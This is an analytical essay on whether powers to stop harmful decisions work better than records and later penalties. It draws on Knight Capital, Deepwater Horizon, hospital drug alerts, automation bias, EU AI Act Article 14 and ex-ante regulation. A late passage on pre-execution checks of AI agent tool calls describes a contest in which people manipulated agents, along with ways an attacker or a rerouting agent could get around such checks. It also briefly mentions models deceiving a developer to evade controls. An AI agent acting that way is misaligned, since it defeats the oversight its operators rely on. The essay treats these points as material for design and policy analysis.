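Staff had the authority to shut the system down but did not know what was wrong with it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers send faulty orders too. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm had not linked it to order entry. The rule required an automatic block, but at Knight, orders continued after the firm exceeded a capital limit unless someone noticed the figure on a screen, understood it and acted.

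Trading systems record every order, so the SEC could reconstruct the morning in detail. According to the SEC's findings, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Fourteen months later, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to settle the agency's first case under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss. A larger penalty might not have made Knight more careful, since the firm already stood to bear the whole trading loss.

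The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 per cent. The rest stood, because the other parties were entitled to rely on them. The losses brought Knight to "the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within about a week, a group of investors rescued it with $400 million in return for roughly 70 per cent of the company, which left the existing shareholders with roughly 30 per cent. Knight later merged with a rival, Getco.

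### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig drilling the Macondo well, in 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed the drill crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement to seal the bottom of the well. On 20 April 2010 the three companies were preparing to close the well until BP was ready to produce oil from it.

BP had already skipped a test of the cement that would have taken 10 to 12 hours and cost about $528,000, by one BP manager's estimate. The U.S. District Court (2014) in New Orleans, which tried the civil claims, found that the test would have shown that the cement was in the wrong place. It concluded that BP had skipped the test mainly to save time and money.

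The crew carried out a negative pressure test, which involves reducing the pressure in the well to zero and seeing whether it rises again. If it does, something is leaking in. That evening the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch and stayed there. A second pipe into the well was blocked, so it showed no flow for 30 minutes. BP's supervisors and the Transocean crew accepted the second result and declared the test a success. They attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", an explanation that nobody defended at the trial.

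At 8:52 pm one of the supervisors, Don Vidrine, called Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. According to BP's notes of a later interview, Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure in one pipe and none in the other. Vidrine replied that he was satisfied with the test. The call ended at 9:02 pm. Twelve minutes later, Vidrine had the crew resume using seawater to replace the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil and gas.

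Several people could have stopped the work. Vidrine had the final say on whether the test had succeeded, but the Transocean crew could halt the job if they were worried, and BP could not force them to continue. Hafle could have looked at live data from the well on his computer. The U.S. District Court found that they still had 36 minutes after the call to close the well. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) says a federal investigation found that the crew's failure to stop work was one of the contributing causes.

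Anyone could stop the job on the Deepwater Horizon, but it could continue without the agreement of anyone outside the rig. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), the rig was sending data to shore, but apparently no one there had to review the test results before work went on.

The last protection was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. When mud began to shoot up onto the rig, the crew closed the preventer, but the oil and gas already above it kept rising and exploded, killing eleven men. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) reports that the explosion probably triggered an automatic system for cutting the drill pipe and sealing the well, but that this system also failed.

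The fullest set of the rig's data sank with it, but a Halliburton subsidiary had been sending a smaller set ashore. BP's accident report omitted the call to Hafle and stated that the investigators had found no evidence that the supervisors consulted anyone outside their team about the pressure. The U.S. District Court called the statement "patently false" because the investigators had known about the call. Their interview notes became evidence at the trial.

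Oil escaped for 87 days. Nobody could meter it, and experts at the trial estimated the total at between 2.4 million and 6 million barrels. The U.S. District Court (2015) put it at 4 million, of which 3.19 million reached the Gulf of Mexico and response crews captured the rest. The maximum civil fine depended on how much oil reached the Gulf. At $4,300 a barrel, the rate for gross negligence, the court's estimate made the maximum $13.7 billion. BP's estimate would have made it $10.5 billion, and the government's $18 billion.

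BP puts its total costs from the Deepwater Horizon disaster at more than $65 billion, and few companies have paid so much for one. In November 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes and to pay $4 billion. Transocean agreed to plead guilty to a pollution offence two months later. A court found BP grossly negligent and 67 per cent at fault, and Transocean negligent and 30 per cent at fault, according to vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*. In 2016 a judge approved BP's settlement of up to $20.8 billion with the federal government, five states and local authorities.

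The supervisors received much lighter treatment. Prosecutors charged Vidrine and his colleague Robert Kaluza with manslaughter but dropped those charges in 2015. Vidrine admitted a minor pollution offence and received ten months' probation, a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence, and nobody went to prison.

### What recovered in the Gulf

Some harm from the BP oil spill remains even though BP could pay and the evidence against it was strong. Other damage was temporary. At the height of the spill, the government closed more than a third of the Gulf's federal waters to fishing, but it reopened all of them within a year. BP paid fishermen, hotels and other businesses billions of dollars for lost income.

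Clean-up workers who said that oil and chemicals had made them ill did much worse. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that courts had dismissed all but a handful of about 4,800 lawsuits over such illnesses. Some workers may have been ill for other reasons, but many could not prove how much of any chemical they had taken in, partly because nobody had measured it at the time.

Wildlife recovery is harder to measure because much of the Gulf had not been studied before the spill. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, appointed by President Obama, judged the existing knowledge of the Gulf's deep waters and coastal habitats inadequate. It also warned that the effects of oil spills can unfold over decades.

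Later studies support that warning, although recovery has varied greatly:

- Brian Silliman and colleagues found that oiled marsh plants in Louisiana largely grew back within about 18 months where their roots had survived. Where the roots died, the shoreline eroded more than twice as fast as before, and the lost land did not return.
- Lori Schwacke and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the dolphin population of Barataria Bay, one of the worst-hit areas, would fall by 45 per cent and take 35 years to recover. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 18 to 67 years.
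- Some of the deep-sea corals that the oil damaged were hundreds of years old. Fanny Girard and colleagues projected that the injured colonies could need up to three decades to look healthy again, and that some of their branches would die.

BP's settlement set aside up to $8.8 billion for restoring nature, but people have not always agreed on how to use the money. The largest project was a roughly $3 billion channel to carry river mud into Louisiana's shrinking marshes. Opponents argued that the fresh water would harm oyster beds, fisheries and the dolphins that the spill had injured. Louisiana cancelled the project in July 2025, after spending more than $500 million on it.

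### Which harms money can repair

These cases contain harms of three classes, which depend on what a payment can do for the victim.

| Class of harm | When a harm belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Money can repair it | The victim can replace what they lost, and someone can pay for it | JPMorgan's trading loss, a Gulf hotel's lost bookings |
| Money repairs it for some victims only | Some victims cannot prove their claims, cannot wait, or find that too little money is left | Losses of Knight's old shareholders, illnesses among clean-up workers |
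| Money cannot repair it | No payment can replace what the victim lost | The eleven deaths, the eroded marsh |

Deepwater Horizon produced all three, so calling a decision "financial" or "environmental" does not settle whether people can undo its effects.

Many financial mistakes are easy to reverse if someone catches them quickly. In August 2013 a software error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 wrongly priced options orders to American exchanges. The exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. Goldman lost $38 million, although the SEC estimated it could have lost $500 million. Knight Capital got far less relief because most of its trades did not meet the exchange's conditions for cancellation.

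The size of a loss matters less than whether the firm can survive it. Knight lost less than a tenth of what JPMorgan did but came much closer to ruin. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million in 1995 for Barings, a London bank founded in 1762. Barings could not cover the loss, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1. The exchange could not cancel the trades, and no court could have recovered such a sum from Leeson.

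Repaying lost savings may come too late to undo the harm. Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in 2008. The Justice Department's fund for his victims made its last payment at the end of 2024, after returning about 94 per cent of the losses it had accepted as proven. That share is unusually high for a fraud, but repayment took sixteen years and did not include interest. Some victims had meant to retire on the money, and others died before they received it.

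Nature can also recover from serious damage. An accident in Switzerland in November 1986 closely resembles the plant director's discharge. A warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel, and water from the fire hoses washed pesticides into the Rhine, killing eels for about 400 kilometres downstream. The pesticides then washed away, and within a few years small animals from tributaries and undamaged stretches had recolonised the river.

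Animal populations can differ in whether they recover from the same accident. Thousands of sea otters died when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and officials declared the otter population recovered 25 years later. One group of killer whales lost nine of its 22 members soon after the spill, has produced no surviving calves since, and will probably die out.

Research suggests that damaged ecosystems commonly recover, but slowly and often incompletely. A 2017 study by David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues compared recovering sites around the world with undamaged ones. The recovering sites had on average about half as many organisms and roughly 30 per cent fewer species. Even a full recovery does not make up for what people and wildlife lost in the meantime.

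A related review of 400 studies of damaged ecosystems weakens the case for relying on compensation. Holly Jones and colleagues found that active restoration did not, on average, produce a faster or more complete recovery than ending the damage alone. The finding may understate the value of restoration, since people may choose to restore the places least able to recover by themselves. But if it is right, much of the recovery happens whether or not the polluter pays, and a larger award may not speed it up.

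At the chemical plant, whether the river can recover depends partly on facts the director could find out beforehand. If the solvent breaks down quickly and there are healthy fish upstream, the river may recover in a few years. If the fish live only in that stretch, one night's discharge could wipe out the population. When nobody knows which is true, there is value in waiting. A bank can ask similar questions about its trader's order, chiefly how large the loss could be relative to its capital and whether the other party could reverse the trade.

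### AI-assisted decisions in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in lending, trading, permitting or environmental review in which a person overrode an AI system's warning and a penalty followed. Such overrides may still be common or harmful. Penalties can come late, as when JPMorgan paid its first fines well over a year after disclosing its losses, and a firm may never publicise an override that nobody investigates. American agencies have begun using AI tools to search and analyse environmental reviews, but the effects of a bad decision based on these tools might appear only years after construction.

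The older cases are a reasonable guide to what happens after the harm, because a bankruptcy or a fish kill is no easier to reverse when the warning came from an AI system. But they are a poor guide to how often people will ignore such warnings. Vidrine had to interpret two conflicting pressure readings, whereas an AI adviser might have told him plainly that the test had failed. He might have taken that more seriously, or dismissed it because he had grown used to false alarms. The cases are also famous because they ended badly. Overrides that prove right usually leave no official report, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often overriding a warning is a mistake.

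In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that its AI lending model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested the model for this, which would mean that no one had a test result to act on.

In January 2025, the SEC fined the investment manager Two Sigma $90 million over a weakness in its controls on the computer models it uses to choose investments. By March 2019, employees had recognised that staff could alter the models without proper approval, but the firm did not fix the weakness until August 2023. In the meantime, a researcher made unauthorised changes, and some client funds earned more than they otherwise would have while others lost $165 million. The warning came from people rather than an AI system, and it concerned access to the models rather than any particular trade.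 Two Sigma repaid the $165 million, which was possible because it could identify the clients who had lost money and had enough to pay them.

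## Whether a power to stop prevents harm, and what it costs

A block prevents harm only if people can't easily get round it, and it does harm when it stops the wrong thing. Both limits apply even where the case for a block looks strong, as it does for keeping the valves shut if no payment can bring back the fish. The best evidence on both points comes from hospitals, which have used soft and hard stops in prescribing software for many years. Most of that software checks orders against fixed rules and contains no AI.

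### Alerts that doctors can dismiss

Doctors override most of the drug warnings they see. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites override rates of 46 to 96 per cent. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 drug interaction warnings.

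Many of these overrides may have been right. According to AHRQ, the share that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent, depending largely on the type of alert. At the Saudi hospital, the two most common reasons, which accounted for 60 per cent of overrides, were that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, as the alert recommended. A doctor can therefore override a warning and still act on it, although choosing a reason from a menu doesn't prove that the doctor followed through.

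Alerts are also often irrelevant. In the studies AHRQ cites, between 8 and 83 per cent of alerts pointed to a real problem. At the low end, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 92 per cent of the time.

People often blame high override rates on "alert fatigue", meaning that doctors see so many useless warnings that they learn to ignore the useful ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked at 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They point out that a fatigued doctor should ignore every kind of alert at a similar rate. If doctors override one kind much more than another, they may have misjudged that risk or the alert may be badly designed, and showing fewer alerts would not solve either problem.

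Even so, soft stops do some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that prescribing improved in 58 of 69 studies. Most of the studies were weak, and improvement was less common in the better-designed randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56). Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and 7 of them found a benefit.

Better-targeted alerts may help more. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients, in which the one that used details from each patient's record produced 93 per cent fewer alerts and was more accurate. An AI adviser might improve on fixed rules in the same way, so people may override its warnings less often than they override those of older software.

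### A randomised trial of a nearly hard stop

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but it is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing the two drugs together at two Philadelphia hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007, and published the results in 2010. They randomly assigned almost 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners to either the block or the usual practice, a warning call from a pharmacist.

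According to Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, a window told clinicians that the system could not process the order and that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could then call the pharmacy, which made the block a hard stop in most cases. They could also lift the block themselves by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, but they did this for only seven alerts.

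With the block, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 per cent of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent of 148 equivalent orders in the other group. The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because the block had interfered with the treatment of four of the 52 patients whose orders had triggered it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it preventively. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board had been so sure the block would work that it at first questioned whether leaving the other group without it was ethical.

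The trial does not show that the block did more harm than good. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar also note that they would have needed to review more patients' records to learn how much bleeding the drug combination caused, so the trial counted the delays but not the bleeding that the block may have prevented.

It also compared the block with a phone call, so it can't show how much better a hard stop is than an on-screen warning. Four studies compared hard and soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. Other research on hard stops reports that some clinicians avoided the blocked procedure altogether, so dangerous orders in a hospital's software could fall without a matching fall in dangerous treatment.

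### Following a machine that is wrong

A power to stop an AI system is useful only if somebody notices that the system is wrong. People often don't because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the computer caught 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without one caught 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

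Experts make the same mistake. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

Training may not be enough to stop people from following wrong advice from an AI. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. The doctors given the errors scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The cases did not involve real patients.

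Doctors dismiss most alerts but accept wrong diagnoses, possibly because an alert interrupts someone who has already decided what to do, while a diagnosis offers an answer to someone still looking for one. If so, the plant director, who wants the valves open, is likely to dismiss a sound warning, and a night operator with no view of his own is more likely to follow a bad recommendation.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. They cannot reliably tell good advice from bad, and they often make the result worse when they intervene. In his earlier experiments with Yiling Chen, people predicted whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again. They did worse than the algorithm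 even when they could see its predictions, and they could not judge how accurate those predictions were.

Green's second objection is that human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong, which makes the overseer a "moral crumple zone". Before a public body approves the system, he would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its overseers can do their job.

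Green's argument counts against both views, because defenders of the override assume that the person with the final say can recognise a mistaken warning, and supporters of a stop button assume that whoever holds it can recognise a mistaken action. Green's own remedy takes effect in advance, when an agency adopts a system, but it would not block a particular decision later.

Better design can help people notice errors. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them stop and think, for example by having them decide before they saw the recommendation. People also liked these versions least, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

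### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. To the extent that it is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
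- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Like the Act's logging duties, these requirements first apply in December 2027.

These powers do not restrain the person in charge. Even if the law had covered the plant's system, the director could have complied with Article 14 and still opened the valves.

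The exception is a rule for systems that identify people remotely. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Like a hard stop, the rule prevents one person from acting alone, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from it.

Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, but knowing about the bias does not ensure that people resist it. The planted errors misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output critically.

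### Checking an AI agent before it acts

An AI agent acts through calls, which are requests to use a tool such as a payment service or a database. Software can check each call and refuse it before it runs. Nian and colleagues tested such a check, which added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set that researchers had compiled, and wrongly blocked 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

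These are good results, but they come from the researchers' own tool and a small set of chosen attacks. Someone who knows how the check works could design an attack to get past it. The error rate is also uncertain, since 1.2 per cent of 500 is only six calls. If the 500 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4 and 2.6 per cent.

Even a low error rate creates a lot of work at scale. A company whose agents make 100,000 harmless calls a day would have 1,200 of them wrongly blocked. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, that takes 40 hours a day, or five people working full time. Because the error rate is uncertain, the reviews could take between about 13 and 87 hours a day.

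Suppose that ten harmful calls also arrive each day and the check catches them all. The reviewers then see 1,210 blocked calls, of which fewer than 1 per cent are harmful, a much lower share than for even the least relevant hospital alerts in AHRQ's review. A reviewer who approved everything would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would let through every harmful call. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests for approval lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. In practice, a hard stop could then become a soft stop that a second person clicks through instead of the first.

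The company could let every block stand without review, but it would then lose the 1,200 harmless actions. It could also let the agent find another way to do the task, which would save work but give a manipulated agent another chance to get around the rule.

One clear advantage of a block outside the AI model is that nobody can persuade it to ignore a rule. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest with a $5,000 prize in which people tried to manipulate an AI agent. Uchi Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, which develops such checks. People succeeded in 74.6 per cent of attempts when the check's rules were permissive, and in none of 879 attempts when the rules were strict. But a policy that refused every call would also have let no attacks through, so the second result doesn't show that the agent could still do useful work.

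Developers seem to describe logs of their AI agents more often than ways to stop them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only six clearly explained where a person or a rule could halt the agent. Companies may have controls that they don't describe in public. But the sample favoured technically detailed documents, so a typical document may contain even less.

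### Harmful decisions made of permitted steps

A check on each action can miss a harmful plan in which every step is allowed. Uchibeke acknowledges that his system does not protect against permitted actions with unintended side effects.

In one of his examples, an agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. The first limit alone would let it make a thousand payments of $4,999. The daily limit prevents that, but the agent could still pay $25,000 a day to a useless supplier for a month and lose $750,000 without breaking either limit.

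The chemical plant could have the same problem. Suppose an interlock keeps the valves shut above 50 milligrams of solvent per litre, and the tank holds a million litres at 80 milligrams per litre, or 80 kilograms of solvent in all. If the director adds an equal amount of clean water, the concentration falls to 40 milligrams per litre and the valves open, but the river still receives all 80 kilograms. American discharge permits generally limit the mass of a pollutant as well as its concentration, so dilution would not get around them. The director could still send small amounts through several outlets if each had its own limit.

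People also use such gaps without bad intentions, as Citigroup's staff did in 2018 when they split the rejected order to complete a legitimate trade.

Some rules cover a sequence of actions. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids an agent to contact an outside network after it has read sensitive data, unless the sensitive parts have been removed first. Such a rule requires the software to keep a record of the agent's earlier actions. Someone also has to think of the dangerous combination in advance, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tools.

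The record has an advantage here because an investigator who reads a month of payments can see that they made no sense together, even if nobody had written a rule against them. Reading the record after the first week may also make it possible to stop the later payments.

### Delays and emergencies

Every power to stop harmful projects can also delay useful ones. In a 2023 study of large American energy and transport projects, Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson found that opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects that needed a full environmental review. A lawsuit does not always halt construction, but one that halts a solar project can keep a coal or gas plant running longer, even though the law it relies on was meant to protect the environment.

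A stop can also make an emergency worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day when it fell by 7 per cent. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the rule could lock them in. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so the rule was probably only part of the cause of the sell-off.

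Designers also have to decide what happens when the block fails. Uchibeke's system refuses every call if it can't reach the service that checks them, unless the operator has chosen otherwise. That is sensible for payments, which can usually wait an hour. At the chemical plant, the same design could keep the valves shut during a network failure while the tanks overflowed. Letting calls through would avoid this, but someone could then get past the check by disconnecting it.

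An emergency may also leave no time to find whoever can lift the block. In the Philadelphia trial, a pharmacist could be reached by phone, yet patients still went without drugs for up to three days. If only a regulator could lift a plant's block, the regulator would need someone available outside office hours who understood the chemistry and would accept responsibility for the decision.

### Who controls the stop

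The power to stop an action protects people only if the right person controls it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. On many planes, someone in the cockpit could refuse entry even to a crew member with the emergency code. The designers had planned for a dangerous person outside the cockpit. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked out the captain, using a lock that worked as intended, and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

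An AI system's power to block actions could have the same weakness. A manager who controls it could stop an honest engineer from shutting down a dangerous process, or an attacker who took it over could halt a power station. A developer could use it to extract better terms from a customer that depends on the system. Such acts may leave a good record, but the harm would already have happened by the time anyone read it.

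Other people use a power to stop lawfully, but for a purpose it may not have been meant to serve. In 2021 a judge froze enrolment at the University of California, Berkeley, after a neighbourhood group sued under the state's environmental review law. The group complained that more students meant more noise and more pressure on housing. The university said it would have to enrol about 3,000 fewer students than planned. When the state's highest court refused to lift the freeze in March 2022, legislators changed the law within two weeks. The neighbours may have had a fair complaint, but they were not accountable to the students who would have lost their places.

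Even a well-meaning official may stop too much. If a drug regulator approves a medicine that kills people, journalists and politicians will want to know why. If the regulator delays a medicine that would have saved the same number of people, most of their families will never know that it could have saved them. An official who can expect blame only for harmful approvals has a reason to delay too many medicines.

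The person who stops a decision should therefore have to answer to a forum, just like the person who makes it. People affected by an AI agent rarely seem to have such a forum. Shi and DiFranzo found that only one of the 63 documents they studied clearly explained how a user or outsider could challenge what an agent had done.

A power to stop can also go unused, as it did in the Deepwater Horizon and Knight Capital cases. An automatic block avoids this problem, but only if someone has foreseen the danger and connected the block.

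### Blocking only a few kinds of act

Supporters of a power to stop can accept all these drawbacks and argue that they are justified only for a small class of acts. Strom draws this lesson from his trial. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, he thinks hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is a doctor who prescribes the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Shi and DiFranzo likewise want people to focus on actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, cases of great uncertainty, and actions that affect outsiders.

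The burden falls sharply when the check covers fewer acts. The figures in this table are based on a check that wrongly blocks 1.2 per cent of harmless acts of each kind, with each review taking two minutes.

| What the company checks | Harmless acts a day | Wrongly blocked | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call its agents make | 100,000 | 1,200 a day | 40 hours a day |
| Payments and deletions | 1,000 | 12 a day | 24 minutes a day |
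| Valve openings at the plant | 20 | About one every four days | Two minutes every four days |

A reviewer who sees one blocked valve opening every four days has time to examine it properly. But a mistake may cost much more, because a plant can lose a lot of money while its valves stay shut. Over ten years the check would wrongly block about 876 openings. If it also prevented one $100 million spill in that time, it would be worth having as long as the average wrongful block cost less than about $114,000. The average could easily be higher if a wrongful block could burst a tank.

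The reply also depends on someone choosing in advance the right acts to block. Whoever draws up the list will probably include acts like those behind the last disaster, but may miss new dangers. JPMorgan's traders built up their position through many ordinary trades, none of which would have looked dangerous enough to block. The list is also likely to grow, since anyone who removes a block can expect blame if an accident follows, while the burden of keeping it is spread over everyone who has to wait.

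Hospitals have some experience of managing such lists. AHRQ describes a review of eight studies on how hospitals choose their alerts. All eight described a committee, usually including doctors and pharmacists. In four studies the committee looked at how often alerts appeared and how often clinicians overrode them, and in four it received suggestions from staff. A company could likewise use its log of overrides to find blocks that mostly stop harmless acts. But the review found too few studies to say which way of choosing alerts works best.

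## Arrangements that combine a record with a limited power to stop

Even a well-chosen list of hard stops leaves out most decisions. For the rest, firms and regulators can use arrangements between a log alone and an absolute veto. Some slow the decision down or bring in another person, and others ensure in advance that victims can be compensated. Most of the working examples come from outside AI.

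### A delay before the act

Under a fixed delay, the plant director can still override the warning, but the valves stay shut for, say, four hours afterwards. This gives him time to reconsider and other people time to object.

Some American states make people wait several days between buying a gun and taking it home. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin followed changes in these laws from 1970 and estimated in 2017 that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 per cent. Other differences between the states could explain part of the fall. Since October 2024, British banks have had a similar power to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they reasonably suspect fraud, while they contact the customer or the police.

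A wait helps most when someone is acting on impulse or under a fraudster's influence. Neither may be true of the director, and his tanks will be fuller in four hours. The plant also pays for every delay, whether or not the override is sound. If each delay costs $20,000 and one override in 200 would cause a $100 million spill, the plant spends $4 million for every harmful discharge it delays. The delays are worthwhile only if somebody then stops more than 4 per cent of those discharges.

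### A second approval

Requiring a second person's approval is a mild form of hard stop, which that person can lift. It works best if that person has no stake in the outcome. Organ donation laws in American states, for example, generally bar the doctor who declares a patient dead from helping to remove or transplant the organs.

Requiring more approvals does little to prevent errors if the approvers all make the same mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. All three people who approved the payment had misunderstood the same software setting. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the bank won its case only on appeal, two years later. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if they judge independently, but a second reviewer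 who simply trusts the first will not catch any more errors.

At the chemical plant, the second person could be an engineer from another firm whose pay does not depend on production. She would not profit from the discharge, but she would also lose nothing if the tanks burst, so she may refuse too often unless she has to answer for her refusals as well.

### Immediate notice to an outsider

The plant's software could also report each override to a regulator that can ask a court to stop the discharge. The regulator would then have a chance to act before the harm occurs, though it would have no veto.

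American merger law combines a notice with a delay. Since the 1970s, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If the agencies object, they can ask a judge to block the deal. Before this requirement, they often had to sue after the companies had merged, when separating them was much harder.

A notice is useless if nobody reads it. JPMorgan's regulator received reports in 2012 that the bank had breached its risk limits and did nothing with them. Merger officials can handle the notices they receive partly because they investigate fewer than one deal in twenty at length. If the chemical firm sent forty override notices a week, most of them about trivial warnings, the regulator would probably stop opening them. The director could also avoid sending notices by choosing a system that warns less often.

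Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But these reports usually follow the harm, since most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls.

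### Checking a system before anyone uses it

A regulator can also examine an AI system before it makes or influences any decision. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, distinguishes the stage at which a rule applies from the stage at which someone checks compliance.

An ex-ante rule, in this usage, applies before a firm trains its system, for example by banning certain data. An ex-interim rule applies to the trained system before the firm puts it to use. An ex-post rule applies to the results. A regulator can check compliance at the stage where the rule applies or later. Discrimination law often relies on later checks. A court may ask whether an employer had a good business reason for the design of its hiring software, but only after the software has favoured men.

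A regulator can run a lending model on test cases before a lender uses it on applicants. Human judgement has no real equivalent of this ex-interim stage, because nobody can fully examine how a loan officer will decide before she meets her first customer.

In an example from the chapter, a lender chooses between a risky model that lends widely and a cautious one. The regulator values the risky model at 5 if the economy is strong and −1 if it is weak, and the cautious model at 2 either way. The lender always earns more from the risky model. Three times in four, the training data suggest a strong economy, and the economy then turns out strong two-thirds of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, the data show that the economy will certainly be weak. The regulator wants the risky model only when the data suggest a strong economy. The table compares four ways of regulating the lender, where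 c is the cost of examining the model.

| Approach | What the lender does | Lender's average profit | Regulator's average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Always uses the risky model | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad outcome | Always uses the cautious model | 2.5 | 2 |
| Examination before use | Uses the risky model only when the data look good | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
| Examination only after a bad outcome | Same | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

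The heavy penalty makes the lender too cautious because it punishes bad luck as well as bad decisions. A milder penalty could produce the regulator's preferred choices without any examination. In the example, it would have to leave the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 after a bad outcome. But the regulator would need to know a lot about the lender's profits to find that range.

Examining the model only after a bad outcome costs a quarter as much, because a lender that follows the rule has a bad outcome only one time in four. This works equally well here because the lender fears the penalty. If a firm has too little to lose, the regulator has to examine the model before use. Gillis and colleagues reach the same conclusion for cases where the scope for later punishment is limited. An ex-interim rule can be a power to stop or a form of later accountability, depending on when someone checks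 compliance.

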